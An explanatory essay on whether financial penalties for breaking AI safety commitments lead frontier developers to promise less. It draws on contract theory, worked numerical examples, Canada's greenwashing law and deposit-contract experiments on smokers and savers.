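# Do Financial Penalties for Breach Lead AI Developers to Promise Less?

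## What is a forfeit-backed commitment, and which AI promises come close to one?

A forfeit-backed commitment is a promise whose maker loses something of value, usually money, if they break it. The forfeit can be a deposit, a bond, a fine or a higher interest rate. A smoker who wants to quit might deposit $200 with a clinic and get it back after six months only if a test finds no trace of nicotine. Economists call this a deposit contract. Companies do something similar when they sell a sustainability-linked bond, a loan from investors whose interest rate depends on whether the company meets an environmental target. A company that borrows $1 billion this way and misses its emissions goal might owe an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest, or $2.5 million a year.

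In both examples, someone other than the promiser can check the result, and breaking the promise triggers the loss whether or not anyone is harmed. The promiser also cannot change the terms alone, so the smoker cannot decide in the fifth month that cigars are allowed.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made many promises about how they will handle dangerous models. Most of these promises are voluntary, and outsiders have little evidence for judging how far to believe them. Financial penalties for breach could make the promises more credible, but they might also lead developers to promise less.

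Whether a forfeit helps depends on three things that can move in different directions. Credibility is how likely outsiders should think the developer is to keep its promise. Ambition is how much the promise requires beyond what the developer would have done anyway. Delivered safety is the precaution the developer actually takes.

A forfeit can make a promise more credible and still reduce the amount of testing, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer would test each new model for four weeks if it had promised nothing. It promises twelve weeks with no forfeit, and outsiders correctly estimate a 25% chance that it will keep its word. If it doesn't, it tests for four weeks, so the average is six. With a large forfeit, the developer promises only five weeks and keeps that promise 95% of the time. Credibility nearly quadruples, but average testing falls to about five weeks. If the developer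 had still promised much more than six weeks, the forfeit would have increased testing. Whether a forfeit leads to more testing therefore depends on how much the developer cuts its promise, which is an empirical question.

Ambition is the hardest of the three to observe because it depends on what the developer would have done without the promise. If a developer already planned four weeks of testing, a promise to test for four weeks has no ambition, however strict its wording. Developers can also deliver more safety than they promise, as a cautious company that dislikes legal exposure might.

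### Five ways a promise can shrink

A developer might consider promising to test every new model for dangerous capabilities for twelve weeks before release, or to pay $50 million if it doesn't. It could make this promise smaller in five ways.

- A lower target: six weeks of testing instead of twelve.
- Vaguer wording: "thorough testing", with no number of weeks.
- More escape clauses, meaning wording that excuses performance in stated circumstances: twelve weeks, unless a competitor has already released a comparable model.
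- A smaller forfeit: $1 million instead of $50 million.
- No promise at all.

Some ways of weakening a commitment do more damage than others. Outsiders can see a lower target and argue, for example, that six weeks is too short. Vague wording is harder to object to and may do more harm, since nobody can collect a forfeit without first showing that the developer fell short. A smaller forfeit leaves the target unchanged but gives people less reason to believe the developer will meet it. An escape clause can be sensible, for instance if it covers an emergency in which releasing a model early would protect people, but it becomes a problem when it covers circumstances the developer expects to arise.

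A lower target can be the better promise, for example when twelve weeks of testing finds nothing that six weeks would miss.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

The promises that matter most here are in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards follow if they find them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published its first framework that September.

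Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise that if a model can do X, the developer will do Y. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, gave an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. If a model could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction with a substantial chance of success, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer may store the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions must not release or keep the model until it can, which probably means pausing development as soon as the warning signs appear.

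Applying even this fairly clear rule takes a lot of judgement. Nobody can directly test whether a model has crossed the line, because volunteers would have to build and release a weapon. Developers mostly rely on easier tests, such as biology and chemistry questions, and reason that a model that does badly on them is still far from the dangerous capability. But a model can also do badly because the testers did not push it hard enough, so a careful developer acts when the results show that the line is near. Lawyers would have plenty of room to dispute the meaning of "substantial chance", "reliably fail" and "highly unlikely" if $50 million depended on them.

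Published frameworks vary in how firmly they bind the developer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with frameworks as of December 2025. Nine of the frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development; Cohere's had neither. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" of a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk. xAI's document, by contrast, outlined thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Under an earlier Google DeepMind framework, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, the company would put a model on hold "or implement additional protocols", and the second option left it a way to continue.

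*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers' frameworks and found that vague commitments made it difficult to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers then used would have scored 54%, compared with a median of about 18%. These scores depend on the graders' own standard of good risk management, so they are weak evidence of how safe any developer is in absolute terms. The finding about vagueness does not depend on that standard, and it matters more for forfeits. The frameworks were mostly voluntary and were written before any developer faced a fine for departing from them, so fear of penalties cannot fully explain the vague drafting.

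Many of the frameworks followed from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

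The forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reprints the full text. Signatories promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and describe what they would do if a model reached one. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to be open about how they were carrying out these commitments and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in checking this.

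This promise includes stopping, but it is less ambitious than it first appears. Each signatory sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has reached them. The text also allows a company's approach to "evolve in the future" as long as it publishes its reasons, and a signatory that ignores the promise entirely pays nothing.

Some companies did ignore the deadline. Four more companies had joined by the end of 2025, bringing the total to twenty, and twelve of the twenty had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not, about ten months after the French summit: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Twenty companies had signed a promise that carried no financial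 penalty for breach, but not all of them had done what they promised.

### Has any developer put money behind a safety promise?

No frontier developer appears to have posted a bond, an escrow payment or a deposit that it would lose for breaking a safety promise. A private contract could contain such a term, but a developer would have little reason to hide it, because a secret forfeit would not make its promises more credible to the public.

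The newest promises follow the same pattern. In October 2026 the White House and several leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes as a voluntary document and a path toward self-regulation. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has committed "voluntarily and unilaterally" to let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access. Amodei adds that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for its mission. That is a reason to take the company's intentions more seriously, but it is not a forfeit, because Anthropic lost the money by keeping to its mission and not by breaking a promise.

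Promises backed by a statutory fine come closest. As quoted by METR, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, and it attaches civil penalties to violations. The EU has a code of practice that covers similar ground. A smoker who puts down a deposit to quit chooses both the goal and the stake, whereas under the California law the state sets the stake and the developer still writes much of the goal. The developer can therefore lower its exposure by writing a less demanding framework.

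Reputation is the other possible forfeit. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, from 2024, argued that companies can violate their frameworks "without serious repercussions". A commenter with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries replied that this was too simple, because a company that abandons a commitment looks hypocritical to its employees and to regulators. It may also face deceptive advertising claims if it used the safety promise to sell a product, and shareholder claims if it is publicly traded. Large organisations also build teams and procedures around a commitment and then find them hard to dismantle.

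All of this is plausible, and some of it could cost real money. But most of these consequences follow only if somebody notices a clear breach. According to the forum post on the Seoul text, people give almost no attention to what the frameworks contain or whether companies follow them. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that all three of the top developers have, within two years, retreated from safety promises they wrote themselves or found ways round them, and that no outside standard stopped them. ARI is campaigning for binding federal rules, so it has an interest in this reading. Still, if it is even roughly right, reputation has not been enough to hold the leading companies to what they first wrote.

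Unlike the smoker, a developer can also avoid a breach by revising its framework first. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. A revision may be an improvement, and a policy on a technology this young ought to change. But a company that changes its promise publicly and gives reasons still complies with the letter of the Seoul commitments, which leaves its critics to argue over whether the new version is weaker.

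### Bonds that pay out when harm occurs

Several proposals for AI risk bonds, also called AI catastrophe bonds, would tie developers' money to safety differently from a forfeit, though the word "bond" makes the two easy to confuse. These bonds are modeled on the ones insurers sell against hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes one version, in which a developer creates a separate legal entity to hold bond investors' money as collateral. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, similar to an insurance premium. If an AI disaster that meets the bond's definition occurs before the bond expires, the collateral goes to cover the damage and the investors bear the loss. Otherwise, they get their money back.

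The proposal puts the expected loss at 2% of the collateral a year, but it puts the coupon at 10% to 14% because investors would want a large premium for a risk that nobody can estimate well. Five developers paying about $10 million a year each could then support $350 million to $500 million of cover. These figures are estimates for a proposed design, and no such bond exists yet.

Unlike a forfeit, a catastrophe bond of this kind pays out because of harm rather than a broken promise. If a developer skips every test it promised and no disaster follows, the bond costs it nothing extra. If a developer keeps every promise and a disaster happens anyway, the bond pays out in full. The developer doesn't lose the collateral in either case, because it belongs to the investors. Taken alone, the bond therefore works as insurance, which can make the insured less careful.

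The proposed remedy for this is a surcharge on the coupon. Independent assessors would rate each developer's safety practices, and riskier developers would pay more. This is closer to a forfeit because the developer's costs depend on its conduct. But the assessors would compare that conduct with a common index, not with the developer's own promises, so a developer would gain nothing by promising less. Building an index that investors trust would be difficult, and the proposal describes only early building blocks, such as existing tests for dangerous capabilities.

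The definition of a disaster can also become narrower. The payout could depend on a court's award of damages, on some measurable event, or on total losses across the industry. Some designs would let each developer write its own definition. Investors lose money only when the definition is met, so they should be happy to accept a lower coupon for a narrow one, and the developer would like the lower coupon too. It is therefore doubtful that investors would charge more for a weak definition, as proponents of these designs hope. Victims, who would want a broad definition, are not party to the sale.

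Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, suggests a mutual insurer, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Unlike in a catastrophe bond, the frontier companies would put their own money at risk. The insurer would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. If it charged a member for breaching a standard even when no accident followed, the charge would effectively be a forfeit, though the members would have set the standard together.

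## Why might a larger forfeit produce a smaller promise?

Goetz and Scott (1980), in *Enforcing Promises*, argued that the damages courts award for broken promises also affect the promises people make. They thought most earlier work on damages had looked only at whether people keep promises they have already made. They concluded that heavier damages lead people to promise less often and to attach more conditions when they do.

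Goetz and Scott treat a promise as information about the future. In their example, a person has $100 to spend over two periods and would normally spend $50 in each. Someone then promises a gift of $50 in the second period. The person believes it, spends $75 now and plans to spend $75 later. If the money arrives, the promise has helped, because without it the person would have spent unevenly, with $50 in the first period and $100 in the second. If the money never arrives, the person has only $25 for the second period and would have been better off without the promise. Goetz and Scott call the gain beneficial reliance and the loss detrimental reliance.

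Outsiders can rely on a safety promise in a similar way. Legislators who believe a developer will hold back a dangerous model might put off passing a law, which makes sense only if the developer keeps its word.

The promiser worries instead about a regret contingency, Goetz and Scott's term for a later event that makes it wish it had never made the promise. For an AI developer, that event might be a competitor preparing to release a comparable model. Breaking the promise would then mean paying damages, so a careful promiser takes precautions in advance. Goetz and Scott describe two kinds. Quality precautions narrow the promise, for instance by making it conditional on the competitor holding back too. Quantity precautions reduce the number of promises made. A rational promiser adds precautions until the burden of the next one would exceed what it saves. Higher damages increase the saving,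 so they lead to more precautions of both kinds.

Some of these precautions are useful. When a developer writes down the circumstances in which it will not delay, outsiders know when not to rely on its promise. Without a penalty, the developer has little reason to write down these exceptions, and outsiders may rely on the promise too much. A forfeit also doesn't deter a developer from making a promise it is certain to keep, since it expects never to pay. Outsiders can't see that certainty, so the forfeit gives them some reassurance.

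Goetz and Scott also worked out how large the damages should be for a promise given without a bargain, such as a promised gift:

D = R − [p / (1 − p)] × B

Here D is the damages, p is the probability that the promiser will perform, R is what the other side loses by relying on a promise that fails, and B is what they gain by relying on one that holds. Suppose p is 0.8, so the fraction in brackets is 4. If R is $30 million and B is $5 million, damages should be $10 million. If B is $7.5 million or more, damages should be zero, even though people who relied on a broken promise lost $30 million. People who rely on promises of this kind gain on average, and full damages would discourage promisers from making them.

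The formula counts the value of knowing in advance but not the value of the thing promised. That works for a gift of money but poorly for AI safety, where a delay may protect people who never heard the promise. A legislature therefore can't use the formula to decide how large a developer's fine should be, though the warning about deterring good promises still applies.

Goetz and Scott expect penalties to deter promises much less when two sides bargain, because someone who wants a firmer promise can pay the promiser more to make up for the extra risk. A published safety framework falls between a bargained promise and an unbargained one. Nobody negotiates its wording with the developer, but the developer hopes to gain something from being believed, such as customers, staff or lighter regulation.

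### Why a promise with no forfeit may earn nothing

The opposing argument is older, and Schelling (1980) gives a well-known version of it in an essay on bargaining. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations, and Schelling argues that it is a privilege because "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". A bank won't lend to a company it could never take to court, so being open to lawsuits lets the company borrow.

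Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to let a prisoner go but fears the prisoner will inform the police. The prisoner would gladly promise not to, but has no way to make the promise binding, so both are worse off.

A developer with nothing to lose may be in a milder version of the prisoner's position. Goetz and Scott also accept that refusing to enforce promises produces more of them but makes each one less reliable. A forfeit can therefore make a larger promise possible by making it believable, or make the same promise too risky to give. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the forfeit and the cost of keeping the promise.

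### A worked example

All amounts in this invented example are in units of $10 million. A firm can promise to delay the release of a dangerous model by t weeks, up to a maximum of ten. It would not delay at all without a promise, so the whole promised delay counts as ambition. Each week of delay costs the firm 1 in normal times, which have a probability of 0.8, and 10 in a close race with a competitor, which has a probability of 0.2. The firm finds out which it faces only after making the promise.

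Outsiders know these costs and odds. The firm gains 2 in contracts, recruitment and goodwill for every week of delay they expect. If it breaks the promise, it pays a forfeit, F, and releases the model at once, since a partial delay would cost money without avoiding the forfeit.

After promising t weeks, the firm keeps its promise if doing so costs no more than the forfeit, F. The weeks cost t in normal times and 10t in a close race, so t must be no more than F in normal times, and 10t must be no more than F in a close race.

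When F = 5, the firm can credibly promise a delay of at most five weeks. Keeping a six-week promise would cost 6 even in normal times, so the firm would rather pay the forfeit of 5. Outsiders can work this out, so they would expect no delay and give it nothing. The firm keeps a five-week promise in normal times and breaks it in a race, when keeping it would cost 50. Outsiders therefore expect 0.8 × 5 = 4 weeks of delay, which earns the firm 8. On average, the delay costs it 0.8 × 5 = 4 and the forfeit costs it 0.2 × 5 = 1, leaving a profit of 3.

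With F = 20, the firm can credibly promise all ten weeks. Outsiders expect it to deliver eight on average, which is worth 16 to the firm. After average costs of 8 for the delay and 4 for the forfeit, the firm makes 4. Average delivery doubles from four weeks to eight, which illustrates Schelling's argument.

With F = 50, a ten-week promise still earns 16 and the delay still costs 8, but the expected forfeit is now 10, so the firm would lose 2. A shorter promise doesn't help. The firm would keep a five-week promise even in a race, because five race weeks cost exactly 50. Outsiders would believe it completely and the firm would earn 10, but the expected cost of delay would be 14 (4 from normal times and 10 from races), for a loss of 4. Even a one-week promise would earn 2 and cost 2.8. The firm therefore makes no promise and does not delay.

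In general, a promise that the firm keeps only in normal times yields 1.6t − 0.8t − 0.2F, or 0.8t − 0.2F. The firm promises F weeks when F is at most 10, and the full ten weeks when F is between 10 and 40. When F is above 40, the expression is negative even for ten weeks, so the firm promises nothing. When it does make a promise, it delivers 80% of it on average.

Raising the forfeit within the range of 10 to 40 does not change the delay. It would have to reach 100 to hold the firm to ten weeks in a close race, and a smaller increase only makes the race more expensive. A firm that could choose its own forfeit would choose 10, the smallest amount that makes the full promise believable.

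F also has to include everything the firm loses by breaking its word. Goetz and Scott discuss reputation, guilt and retaliation as penalties that can replace legal ones or add to them. If the firm would lose 15 in reputation and a new law adds a fine of 30, the total penalty is 45 and the firm promises nothing, although it would have promised ten weeks under either penalty alone.

Now suppose that a week of delay in a close race costs 5 instead of 10. Up to F = 33.3, the firm still promises ten weeks and breaks the promise in races. Just above that point, it does better by promising about 6.7 weeks, which it will keep even in a race, and average delivery falls from eight weeks to 6.7. As F rises further, the firm will keep longer promises in a race, so it promises more. At F = 50 it promises ten weeks again and always keeps the promise. Raising the forfeit from 20 to 35 therefore shrinks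 the promise, but a forfeit of 50 produces more delivery on average than either.

The two cases end differently because the average cost of always keeping the promise differs. In the first, a week costs 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 on average, more than the 2 that outsiders give for it, so no forfeit can make such a promise worth giving. In the second, the average is 1.8, so a big enough forfeit yields a promise that is both ambitious and reliable. Raising the reward has a similar effect. If outsiders in the first case gave 3 for each expected week, the firm would always promise something. Its promise would drop to about 7.3 weeks when F passed 72.7 and return to ten at F = 100. Goetz and Scott make the same point about bargains, that a better return can offset the deterrent.

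None of these thresholds describes a real developer, since the costs and odds are made up.

### Losing ambition and losing empty promises

So far outsiders have been hard to fool. Suppose instead that they take promises at face value and give the firm 2 for every week it promises. With no forfeit, the firm makes the longest promise available, ten weeks, and collects 20. It then releases the model immediately, since it loses nothing by breaking the promise.

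| Forfeit | Informed outsiders, race week costs 10 | Informed outsiders, race week costs 5 | Face-value outsiders, race week costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none promised, 0 delivered | none promised, 0 delivered | 10 promised, 0 delivered |
| 5 | 5 promised, 4 delivered | 5 promised, 4 delivered | 10 promised, 0 delivered |
| 20 | 10 promised, 8 delivered | 10 promised, 8 delivered | 10 promised, 8 delivered |
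| 35 | 10 promised, 8 delivered | 7 promised, 7 delivered | 10 promised, 8 delivered |
| 50 | none promised, 0 delivered | 10 promised, 10 delivered | 10 promised, 8 delivered |

When outsiders take promises at face value, a forfeit of 20 leaves the promise at ten weeks but raises delivery from zero to eight weeks. An observer who read only the promise would think the forfeit had no effect.

The reverse mistake is just as easy. Take a second firm, also facing face-value outsiders, for which a week of delay costs 3 even in normal times. It will not keep a ten-week promise unless the forfeit is at least 30. With a forfeit below 20, it promises ten weeks anyway, breaks the promise, pays the forfeit and still gains. Above 20 it promises nothing, but delivered safety stays at zero. The informed firm in the first column also goes from promising ten weeks to none, between forfeits of 35 and 50.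 A newspaper would report the same retreat for both firms, but outsiders lose eight real weeks of delay when the informed firm stops promising.

In June 2024, Canada's parliament approved Bill C-59, which made companies show proof of their environmental claims. Penalties could reach C$10 million, three times the benefit of the deception, or 3% of worldwide revenue, according to Tri-City News' *Canadian oil consortium scrubs website after Ottawa advances greenwashing laws*. The Pathways Alliance, a group of large oil sands producers, removed everything about environmental goals from its website and social media, as Reuters' *Canada oil sands group removes online content over federal anti-greenwashing rules* (2024) reported. The alliance cited "significant uncertainty" over the law.

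Other companies followed. In National Magazine's *From greenwashing to greenhushing*, Conor Chell, a partner at KPMG Law in Calgary, says that the vast majority of companies removed or heavily revised their disclosures. The proportion may be lower among companies he doesn't see, because his clients include energy firms and companies consult a lawyer when they are worried enough to ask for advice. *C-59* (2025), from the Institute for Sustainable Finance at Queen's University, also describes firms reassessing their claims and in some cases pulling back from major environmental commitments.

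The Canadian government said in its 2025 budget, quoted by the radio station CKOM, that the law was having "the opposite of the desired effect", with some parties slowing or reversing their environmental efforts. It narrowed the law in March 2026. According to the law firm Osler (2026), companies no longer have to substantiate claims about their business activities using internationally recognised methodology, and private parties can no longer take such claims to the Competition Tribunal.

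Wren Montgomery, co-founder of the Greenwash Action Lab, interpreted the same silence differently in the business magazine Corporate Knights. Montgomery cites research that classes half or more of green claims as greenwashing, meaning they make a company look greener than it is. On this reading, many companies that went quiet had only stopped making claims they couldn't support, and the environment lost nothing if those companies had been doing nothing credible to begin with.

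Both readings fit the deleted web pages. Evidence about the projects themselves, such as whether Pathways still meant to build the C$16.5 billion carbon capture scheme it had proposed, would help distinguish them. The government's remark about reversed efforts is at least about conduct, but the government made it while justifying its own change of policy. Canada is also an imperfect comparison for a forfeit, because a company could owe a penalty for an unproven claim, including one about the present, without breaking any promise.

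### Vague wording as a reply to a large forfeit

A firm facing a forfeit of 60 in the original example would promise nothing if its promise had to be clear, but it can make the promise vague. Suppose it promises "an extended period of additional testing" instead of "ten weeks", and anyone who sues over a breach has a one-in-four chance of proving it. The expected forfeit is then 60 ÷ 4 = 15. If outsiders still understand the promise as ten weeks, the firm keeps it in normal times, because the cost of 10 is less than 15, and breaks it in a race. It makes 16 − 8 − 3 = 5 and delivers eight weeks on average.

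Vagueness preserves the promise here. Any chance of proof between one in six and two in three would do the same, because the expected forfeit would stay between 10 and 40. If the chance fell below one in six, the firm would break a ten-week promise even in normal times. An escape clause for close races could spare the firm the forfeit more openly.

This good result depends on outsiders knowing how far to discount a vague promise. If they take the words at face value, the firm will prefer a promise too vague for anyone to prove it was broken, collect its 20 and deliver nothing.

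Laboratory experiments suggest that people are not very good at working out what a vague message hides. In *Hiding an inconvenient truth*, a 2011 study of communication in a public goods game, leaders who knew the value of a joint project were sometimes better off hiding it. When they had to speak precisely, they often lied. When they could be vague, they used vague messages for the intermediate values they wanted to hide. In principle this revealed those values, but the followers did not seem to realise it. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, found that senders profited from vague messages by fooling the less sophisticated receivers. When the experimenters required precise disclosure, the messages became easier to interpret, but fewer types of sender disclosed anything, which is the trade-off Goetz and Scott describe.

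Pressure can also change the kind of deception without reducing the amount. In *The Way People Lie in Markets* (2022), participants who had a reputation to protect moved from lies that others could later detect to lies they could deny. The penalty was a loss of trust rather than money, and the participants were individuals in a laboratory. Companies with legal departments are presumably better than individuals at deniable wording, though.

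Vague terms can also serve a legitimate purpose. In *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, Bernheim and Whinston (1998) argued that a well-designed contract may leave obligations unspecified on purpose, and not only because writing everything down costs too much or people can't think of everything. They found that when a court cannot verify some part of performance, it is often best to leave other parts open too, even parts the court could easily verify.

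Sanga (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argues that if one side's conduct is hard to verify, the contract might give the other side discretion over its own conduct, so that the other side has something to hold back. Sanga tested this on employment contracts at technology companies in the S&P 500. The contracts let employers decide on severance pay in California, where courts won't enforce an employee's promise not to join a competitor, but not in states where courts enforce such promises. This is fairly good evidence that sophisticated parties deliberately leave gaps in contracts to make up for a promise that courts won't enforce.

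Applied to AI, the theory supports leaving some room for judgement, but it gives that discretion to the other party, while developers give it to themselves. The developer's conduct is hard to verify, since outsiders can count weeks of testing but can't easily tell how hard the testers tried. On Sanga's account, the other party should therefore keep some discretion, as a government customer does when it can decide after the fact whether to renew a contract. A framework that lets the developer decide what its own promise requires gives the developer more freedom without giving anyone else something to withhold if the developer performs badly.

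The economist Rasmusen mentions another reason for gaps, which applies more directly. A contract that attaches money to the measurable part of the work may draw effort away from the rest. A developer that owes a large forfeit for falling short of twelve weeks, and nothing for careless work, might run twelve weeks of cheap tests. Schelling, however, argued that where nobody can observe performance, a bargain may have to rest on something observable and somewhat arbitrary, as when an employer treats a certain loss of stock as proof of theft.

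Choi and Triantis, in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, argue that vague terms can be useful because they are expensive to litigate. Their example is the clause that lets a buyer abandon a takeover if the target company suffers a "material adverse change". Commentators wanted numerical thresholds instead, such as a fall in revenue or share price. Choi and Triantis reply that a numerical threshold can be triggered by accident, whereas a seller who has to pay for a long lawsuit over a vague clause will usually sue only if it knows that its case is good. This screening works only when the cost of the lawsuit is within a certain range relative to the amount at stake.

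That gives two reasons to be wary of attaching a very large forfeit to a vague safety promise. The people who might sue a developer know less than it does about what happened inside the company, so their willingness to pay for a lawsuit is weaker evidence of what happened. And as the forfeit grows, weak claims become worth bringing. In the example with a forfeit of 60, suppose a court also had a one-in-ten chance of wrongly finding a breach when the firm had kept its word. Keeping a ten-week promise in normal times would then cost 10 plus an expected 6, while breaking it would cost 15, so the firm would break it and outsiders would stop believing it. A nine-week promise would be credible but would lose the firm 0.6 on average, so the firm would promise nothing. Vague wording gives less protection to a firm that intends to keep its promise than to one that plans to break it.

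Published AI safety policies often use the wording this theory predicts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about significant actions like pausing development, and often leave it unclear who has the final decision. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) analyzes OpenAI's policy line by line and concludes that it requests, but does not require, evaluation of three areas of risk (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself). By the same reading, the policy also only requests that a board committee hold the chief executive to account for bypassing an evaluation.

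Most of these policies predate any fine, so Goetz and Scott's theory implies that they should contain less hedging than they do. Either the developers already feared some other loss, such as a claim for misleading investors, or they hedged because they did not know what the right precautions would be. If they feared another loss, a new fine adds to an existing forfeit, as with the firm that faced 15 in reputation and 30 in fines. If they were only unsure about precautions, much of the vagueness would have existed without any forfeit, and comparing frameworks from before and after a fine is introduced will show more about its effect than counting hedges in either.

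## What do people choose when they set their own stakes and goals?

Goetz and Scott's theory predicts that people who face a penalty will promise less, and deposit contracts allow a fairly direct check. Researchers can offer the same contract to hundreds of people and record how many sign, how much the signers put at risk and what goals they set. Someone who wants to promise less can refuse, stake very little or pick an easy goal. There is plenty of evidence that people refuse, and good evidence that many signers stake little. Evidence about easy goals is much thinner, and this gap matters because AI developers mostly write their own goals.

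### Most people refuse

In 2006 and 2007, marketers from a Philippine bank approached smokers in the street and offered some of them, picked at random, a savings account tied to quitting (Giné, Karlan and Zinman 2010, *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*). Smokers opened the account with at least 50 pesos, about $1, and could add money for six months but not take any out. They then took a urine test for nicotine. Smokers who passed got everything back without interest, and the bank gave the rest of the money to charity. Of the 781 smokers offered the account, 83 (11%) signed up. The rate was 12% when a collector came round each week for deposits, but only 4% when smokers had to take their deposits to a branch.

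The signers were already more hopeful than the refusers. About 74% of them expected to quit within six months, compared with 48% of the refusers. But the offer still had some effect. A year later the bank ran a surprise test with no deposits at stake, and smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, in which roughly 9% to 15% passed. Karlan was president of stickK, a website where people write their own deposit contracts, and Zinman advised it, so both had an interest in a good result. But random assignment and urine tests leave little room for that interest to affect the findings.

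American smokers were about as reluctant, even when the contract was generous. In *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, Halpern, French and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 2,538 people, all employees of the pharmacy company CVS Caremark or their friends and relatives, to five groups. Two groups could earn about $800 for quitting. Two others had to deposit $150 of their own money, which they would get back with about $650 on top if they quit. The fifth received only the usual help with quitting. In the reward groups, 90.0% accepted the offer, compared with 13.7% in the deposit groups.

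Few smokers accepted deposits, but 52% of those who did stayed off cigarettes for six months, against 17% of those who accepted a reward. Much of that gap reflects who accepts a deposit, since people who expect to fail have good reason to refuse one. Halpern and colleagues estimated that, among smokers who would have accepted either, the quit rate was still 13.2 percentage points higher with deposits than with rewards. That estimate depends on how likely the depositors were to quit anyway. Under the least favourable assumption the researchers considered, the advantage halves and could be zero.

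The order reverses when the count includes everyone who received an offer. After six months, 15.7% had quit in the reward groups, 10.2% in the deposit groups and 6.0% in the group with only the usual help. A smoker who had put down $150 was far more credible than one who had not, yet the deposit groups produced fewer non-smokers than the reward groups. The extra $650 probably explains part of the deposit groups' advantage over the group with no incentive.

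Other studies have found people more willing to accept penalties on themselves. *How are Preferences For Commitment Revealed?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) gathered 31 studies, in which 35% of participants did so on average. One reason for this higher figure is that some of the experiments do not ask people for their own money. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021) asked 1,248 members of an American gym to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited often enough over the next four weeks. Up to 64% chose the conditional payment, which required none of their own money. *Deposit?* (Lipman, Boderie and colleagues) reports that far fewer people deposit money than say they would, especially when the whole stake is their own. *Less carrot more stick* (de Buisonjé, 2024) reports that only 12% of employees signed when Royer, Stehr and Sydnor offered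 them a deposit contract for going to the gym.

Even the 35% may overstate how many people really want a penalty. Carrera and colleagues also offered the gym members $80 on condition that they went to the gym *less* often than a set number of times, and 27% to 34% accepted. About half of the people who signed up to go more also signed up to go less, which makes no sense for someone using a contract to fight laziness. Carrera and colleagues think that some people misjudge such offers and others like to say yes. Such mistakes inflate the numbers when few people want the contract. If 5% want it and one person in ten chooses the wrong option by accident, 14% will sign.

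Information about attendance had the opposite effect. The researchers showed some members a record of their past visits and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. In the 2019 version of the study, Carrera and colleagues report that this more realistic picture cut the share of members who agreed to risk the $80 on going more often by 7 percentage points.

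### Signers who choose their own stake often choose the minimum

John (2015), in *When Commitment Fails*, worked with another bank on the same Philippine island and 913 people from low-income areas. Each person planned to save for a coming expense, such as school fees, and chose a target, a date and regular instalments. The bank then offered half of them an account that made the plan binding. Savers set their own penalty, payable to charity if they defaulted on the instalments, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos depending on their savings goal.

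Of the people who received this offer, 27% took it. Of those who took it, 80% chose the lowest penalty the bank allowed, and 55% defaulted. Their penalties were 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

John argues that the penalties were too weak to keep people saving. Almost every saver either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the plan. If illness or job loss had caused most of the defaults, we would expect people to have dropped out throughout the plan. John also found some support for other explanations, including over-optimism about income and conflict within the household.

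Savers who were more aware of their own self-control problems were less likely to open the account, and less likely to default if they did. John argues that people who fully understand their weakness either stay away or choose a contract they will keep, while people who partly understand it choose a weak penalty and then lose the money. If he is right, the small stake is a mistake that better self-knowledge would correct, but fewer people would sign up.

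Ninety percent of the smokers in the Philippines also started low, opening their accounts with the minimum 50 pesos. But most kept adding money, and after six months the average balance was about 550 pesos, or roughly a fifth of a month's income, so the opening deposit understates how much they were willing to risk. The eight or so smokers who opened with more than 50 pesos all passed the test, but they may simply have been the most determined. By the end, smokers who passed had an average of 1,080 pesos at risk, compared with 277 for those who failed. This could be because larger balances kept people from smoking, or because people who had started smoking again stopped adding money.

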